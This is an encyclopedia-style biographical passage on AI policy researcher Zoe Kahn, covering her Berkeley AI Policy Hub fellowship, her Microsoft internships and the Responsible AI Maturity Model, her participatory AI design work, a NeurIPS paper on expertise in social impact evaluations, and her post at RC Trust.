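In December 2024, Kahn received a $20,000 grant from the Center for Effective Global Action, in partnership with GiveDirectly. She does not say what the grant was for, but it may have been for GiveDirectly's next planned test of the new explanation, in text messages and automated calls.

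## The AI Policy Hub, Microsoft and the move to RC Trust

Kahn did most of her fieldwork in Togo while she was a fellow of the AI Policy Hub, a programme that trained Berkeley graduate students in AI policy research. Two University of California centres launched it in March 2022: the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, where Kahn had held a fellowship in her first year, and the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society (CITRIS). The first fellows started that autumn.

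### The fellowship year

CITRIS described the Hub's purpose as training researchers to develop "effective governance and policy frameworks" for AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, helped fund the Hub. According to the institute's *2022 Grants*, fellows received mentoring, training sessions, introductions to policymakers and a chance to present their work in public. Its page *University of California at Berkeley* (October 2023) lists a grant of $600,000. The page dates from after Kahn's year, but it describes the Hub in the same words as *2022 Grants*, so the two probably refer to the same grant.

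CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort* lists six fellows for 2022–23. Five were doctoral students: Alexander Asemota, Micah Carroll, Angela Jin, Cedric Whitney and Kahn. The sixth was a master's student, whose name CITRIS spells Zhouyan Lin in this announcement and Zhouyan Liu in a later one. In 2022, Kahn also began a two-year fellowship in educational technology research.

All six presented at the Hub's first symposium on 20 April 2023, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium*. Computer scientist Stuart Russell and law professor Pamela Samuelson gave the keynotes. Jessica Newman, who co-directed the Hub, said its researchers had to investigate what AI was already doing and also be "looking over the horizon", so that policies would not be out of date when they took effect.

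It is unclear what Kahn presented at the symposium. Neither the Hub's announcements nor her CV gives the subject of her fellowship project, and the CV lists no policy brief. A 92-minute video titled *UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium* may be a recording of that event or a later year's. Her subject was very probably Togo, since her interviews there ended in the month of the symposium. SSRC's undated biography, *Zoe Kahn*, lists Togo as her current project and describes her broader subject as the "unanticipated dynamics, including harms" that AI systems may cause.

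The Hub had three cohorts and 18 fellows in total. A March 2026 CITRIS retrospective, *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*, described the Hub as a response to "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI. Kahn's publications are about privacy, control and relationships within communities. She does not appear to have published an opinion on catastrophic risk, and her fellowship does not show that she holds one.

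### Four summers at Microsoft

Kahn also worked at Microsoft every summer from 2021 to 2024. In 2021 she was a research intern at Microsoft Research, where she worked on a "maturity model" for responsible AI. In 2022 she was a design researcher for Microsoft Office and, according to RC Trust, contributed to guidance on inclusive research. She then spent two summers as a product manager intern on the Office AI team. In 2023 she worked on tools for red-teaming language models, or deliberately trying to make them misbehave to find their weaknesses, and in 2024 she worked on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Only the 2021 internship led to a publication on her CV.

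A maturity model is a set of stages that an organisation can use to judge how well developed its practices are. Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, noted that many companies had adopted principles for responsible AI but struggled to put them into practice. Most of the available checklists and toolkits were for individual staff. The model is for whole organisations, and covers 24 dimensions in three groups:

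| Group | What it covers | Examples of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational foundations | Matters that senior leaders control | Leadership and culture, policy, tools |
| Team approach | How people work together | How early a team considers risks, collaboration between disciplines |
| Responsible AI practice | The work itself | Finding, measuring and reducing risks, privacy, transparency |

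Each dimension has five levels, from "latent" through "emerging", "developing" and "realizing" to "leading". The groups build on one another, so good practice depends on how teams work, and teams depend on what leaders support. Vorvoreanu and colleagues therefore warn against combining the levels into an overall score. A company with excellent tools and indifferent leaders could get the same average as one with poor tools and committed leaders, although leadership matters more. They also ask companies not to use the model to punish teams, and expect most organisations to start near the bottom.

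The researchers drew on more than 80 hours of conversation with about 90 people. They first held 47 interviews with responsible AI specialists and with practitioners such as data scientists and designers. They asked for examples of practices that seemed more or less mature, and drafted the dimensions from the answers. Then 56 experts at Microsoft revised the draft and helped write the levels, in 23 focus groups and 17 further interviews. Vorvoreanu and colleagues report that collaboration emerged as the main driver of maturity across everyone they consulted.

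This is good evidence of what practitioners consider mature. It cannot show that companies at higher levels cause less harm, because nobody compared the levels with results, and the team had not yet piloted the model in May 2023. Most of the experts also worked for one very large company. A later version, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), keeps the 24 dimensions but calls them a framework and an "initial step" towards a maturity model, which fits the evidence better.

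Kahn was the fifth of six authors on the 2023 version, which came out almost two years after her internship. Her specific contribution to the research is not known.

### Public participation in AI

From autumn 2023, Kahn presented her methods to people working on AI policy. At an online discussion run by Connected by Data, an organisation that wants communities to have more say over how others use data, she showed the pictures she had used to explain mobile phone metadata in Togo. Hamilton (2023) reports in *Connected Conversation* that Kahn said people could use the pictures to express their own ideas, and that the pictures worked without an internet connection.

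The discussion then turned to how much people need to know about data before they can help govern it. Some participants thought data literacy was essential. Others replied that organisations use low literacy as an excuse not to consult people, and gave Kahn's techniques as an example of how to consult people who lack it. The best reply was that people who do not understand a system cannot challenge the questions they are asked, so they have to trust whoever is asking.

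That objection applies to the pictures and the four scenarios in Kahn's privacy study, because the researchers chose their content and participants had little basis for proposing alternatives. It applies less to the study's opening questions, which were about village life.

In July 2024 Kahn spoke on a panel about participatory algorithm design at a 90-minute online event that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted with two other bodies. In the news list on her website, however, Kahn called it a workshop at the White House. Deirdre Mulligan, a member of Kahn's thesis committee and then a senior official in the office, gave the closing remarks.

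The official summary, GSA's *Open Government in Action* (2024), does not attribute the panel's points to individual speakers. One point is almost certainly Kahn's, because it uses her terms: designing an algorithm takes both "experiential experts" and domain experts, and all of them deserve to be treated with dignity.

GSA's *Question & Answer Report* (2024) includes Kahn's written reply to an audience member who asked how to get feedback from affected communities in other countries. She said that many of the core problems were the same everywhere, such as deciding which members of a community take part, at what stage, and what they need to know about the system. She added that work abroad may also need trusted local partners, and gave the example of her Togolese collaborator, who warned that private interviews could look secretive.

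Another speaker's case supports Kahn's approach. Erin Dalton directs human services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which had developed a model to identify young children at high risk of abuse so it could offer their families support. Her department simplified the model, but this did little to improve trust. People cared more about whether families would get real help, such as diapers and meals, and whether staff would treat them with respect. Kahn had found something similar in Togo, where villagers had much more to say about their neighbours than about possible uses of phone data. Dalton was describing her own programme, so her account is not strong evidence, but she was reporting that something her department tried had not worked.

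Several of the speakers later organised a day-long workshop for the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, in Yokohama. Kahn is listed second among the twelve organisers. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) admit in their proposal, *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, that there is limited evidence that participation leads to more responsible AI. They also warn of "pseudo-participation", in which an organisation consults people without giving them real influence.

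One of the workshop's themes was therefore how to measure success. Meeting attendance is easy to count but is a poor measure of participants' influence. Saxena and colleagues point to Boston, where a project documented how public comments changed its plans. Kahn's own work has a mixed record by this measure, since her tests in Malawi changed how GiveDirectly explained its targeting but not the targeting itself.

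Most public agencies buy AI systems from companies, so Saxena and colleagues suggest procurement contracts that require the seller to hold public consultations or design sessions with residents. A city that buys a finished product may have no way to change it, however good its consultation is. Kahn did not face this problem in Togo, because she worked with the people who had built the targeting method.

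### Whose expertise counts

Kahn set out the reasoning behind this work most directly in a short paper with Nitin Kohli, her colleague on the privacy study. Kahn and Kohli (2024) wrote *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper is about evaluations of how generative AI affects society, for example through its energy use or handling of personal data. Kahn had already spoken to Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board in July 2024 about what the Togo findings might mean for generative AI.

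Kahn and Kohli start with the example of an aeroplane. Structural engineers know whether the wings will hold and passengers know whether the seats are comfortable, so neither group should make the other's decisions. They like this way of thinking because it means treating every kind of expert with dignity, without assuming that one is more important than another.

They draw two conclusions for AI. The first is that each kind of social impact needs its own mix of experts to evaluate it. For privacy, a technical expert can measure how much training data a model has memorised, but in Togo the specialists had missed the harm done when relatives and neighbours learn a secret.

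The second conclusion concerns who decides what an evaluation covers. Kahn and Kohli discuss a framework written by nearly 60 domain experts from companies, universities, civil society and government. They praise its range but point out that no experiential experts took part. Even a well-done evaluation can miss a harm that is not on its list. Kahn and Kohli suggest, based on Kahn's unpublished paper about intermediaries in Togo, that the framework may need a new category for how generative AI changes relationships between people.

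An appendix sets out a procedure based on the Togo research. An evaluator finds out which experts are already represented, works out who is missing, and seeks them out. The evaluator then asks each group about what it knows best and combines the answers. Kahn and Kohli acknowledge that in Togo they "initially got it wrong" at the fourth step, the questioning, when they first asked about uses of phone data.

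They also compare their approach with value sensitive design, a method associated with Batya Friedman, who led the Rwanda project. Researchers using that method identify stakeholders, everyone a technology affects, while Kahn and Kohli ask whose knowledge an evaluation needs. For the carbon emissions of AI, stakeholders might include people living near data centres, and even rivers. A search for expertise would add people trained to calculate emissions and historians who know how large infrastructure changes a place. People living near the data centres would be on both lists, but for different reasons. Kahn and Kohli see the two approaches as complementary.

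The paper understates how much this difference matters. An evaluator who consults people for what they know could stop once their answers become repetitive, but people who take part because the system affects them keep their claim to be consulted even when they have nothing new to add. The aeroplane example hides this problem because passengers have an interest in the wings too. They cannot calculate the load on a wing, but they can reasonably have a view on how much risk is acceptable. Similarly, villagers in Togo may know little about surveillance and still have a right to a say in whether their government may use their phone records. Matching questions to expertise improves interviews, but it could also keep people out of the most important decisions.

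Kahn and Kohli close with five open questions, including how to choose the experts, what counts as a harm, and what to do when experts disagree, and they twice add "Who decides?" They call the work early and say its limitations are not yet known. They did not evaluate any generative AI system, so the case for including experiential experts rests mainly on one study of phone data in three villages.

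Their test also applies to the Microsoft maturity model. By their definition, a person can be an experiential expert in how an organisation works, so the designers and data scientists the Microsoft team interviewed qualify. The team did not interview people who use Microsoft's products or are affected by them. Those people could probably have said little about a company's internal policies, but more about whether its practice of finding risks had missed any.

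### The post at RC Trust

At RC Trust, Kahn works in the Compliant and Accountable Systems group, led by Jat Singh, a computer scientist who is also a research professor at Cambridge. The group works across both institutions and combines technical research with law and social science to study how to govern new technologies and hold their makers to account. According to the University of Cambridge's *Jat Singh*, its projects have included auditing AI systems and tracking where household devices send people's data. Its project on "data justice", the closest to Kahn's earlier work, produced materials to help policymakers and affected communities understand data governance.

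RC Trust says her particular interest there is combining technical and legal knowledge with lived experience. This adds lawyers to the groups involved in her Togo work, who were mostly villagers, data scientists and economists. In the same announcement, RC Trust mentions that she has worked with people in South Africa and rural Rwanda. The Rwanda work may be the project from her school days or later research, and her CV lists no publication about South Africa.

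Manshul Belani, who studied virtual reality in education, joined the group as a postdoctoral researcher in April 2026 (RC Trust, *Designing Technology Around People*, 2026). In September, RC Trust announced in *Studying AI in Practice* (2026) that Agathe Balayn had also joined, to study how organisations build, buy and evaluate AI. As of December 2026, Kahn has no known publication from her time in the group and no known newer post.
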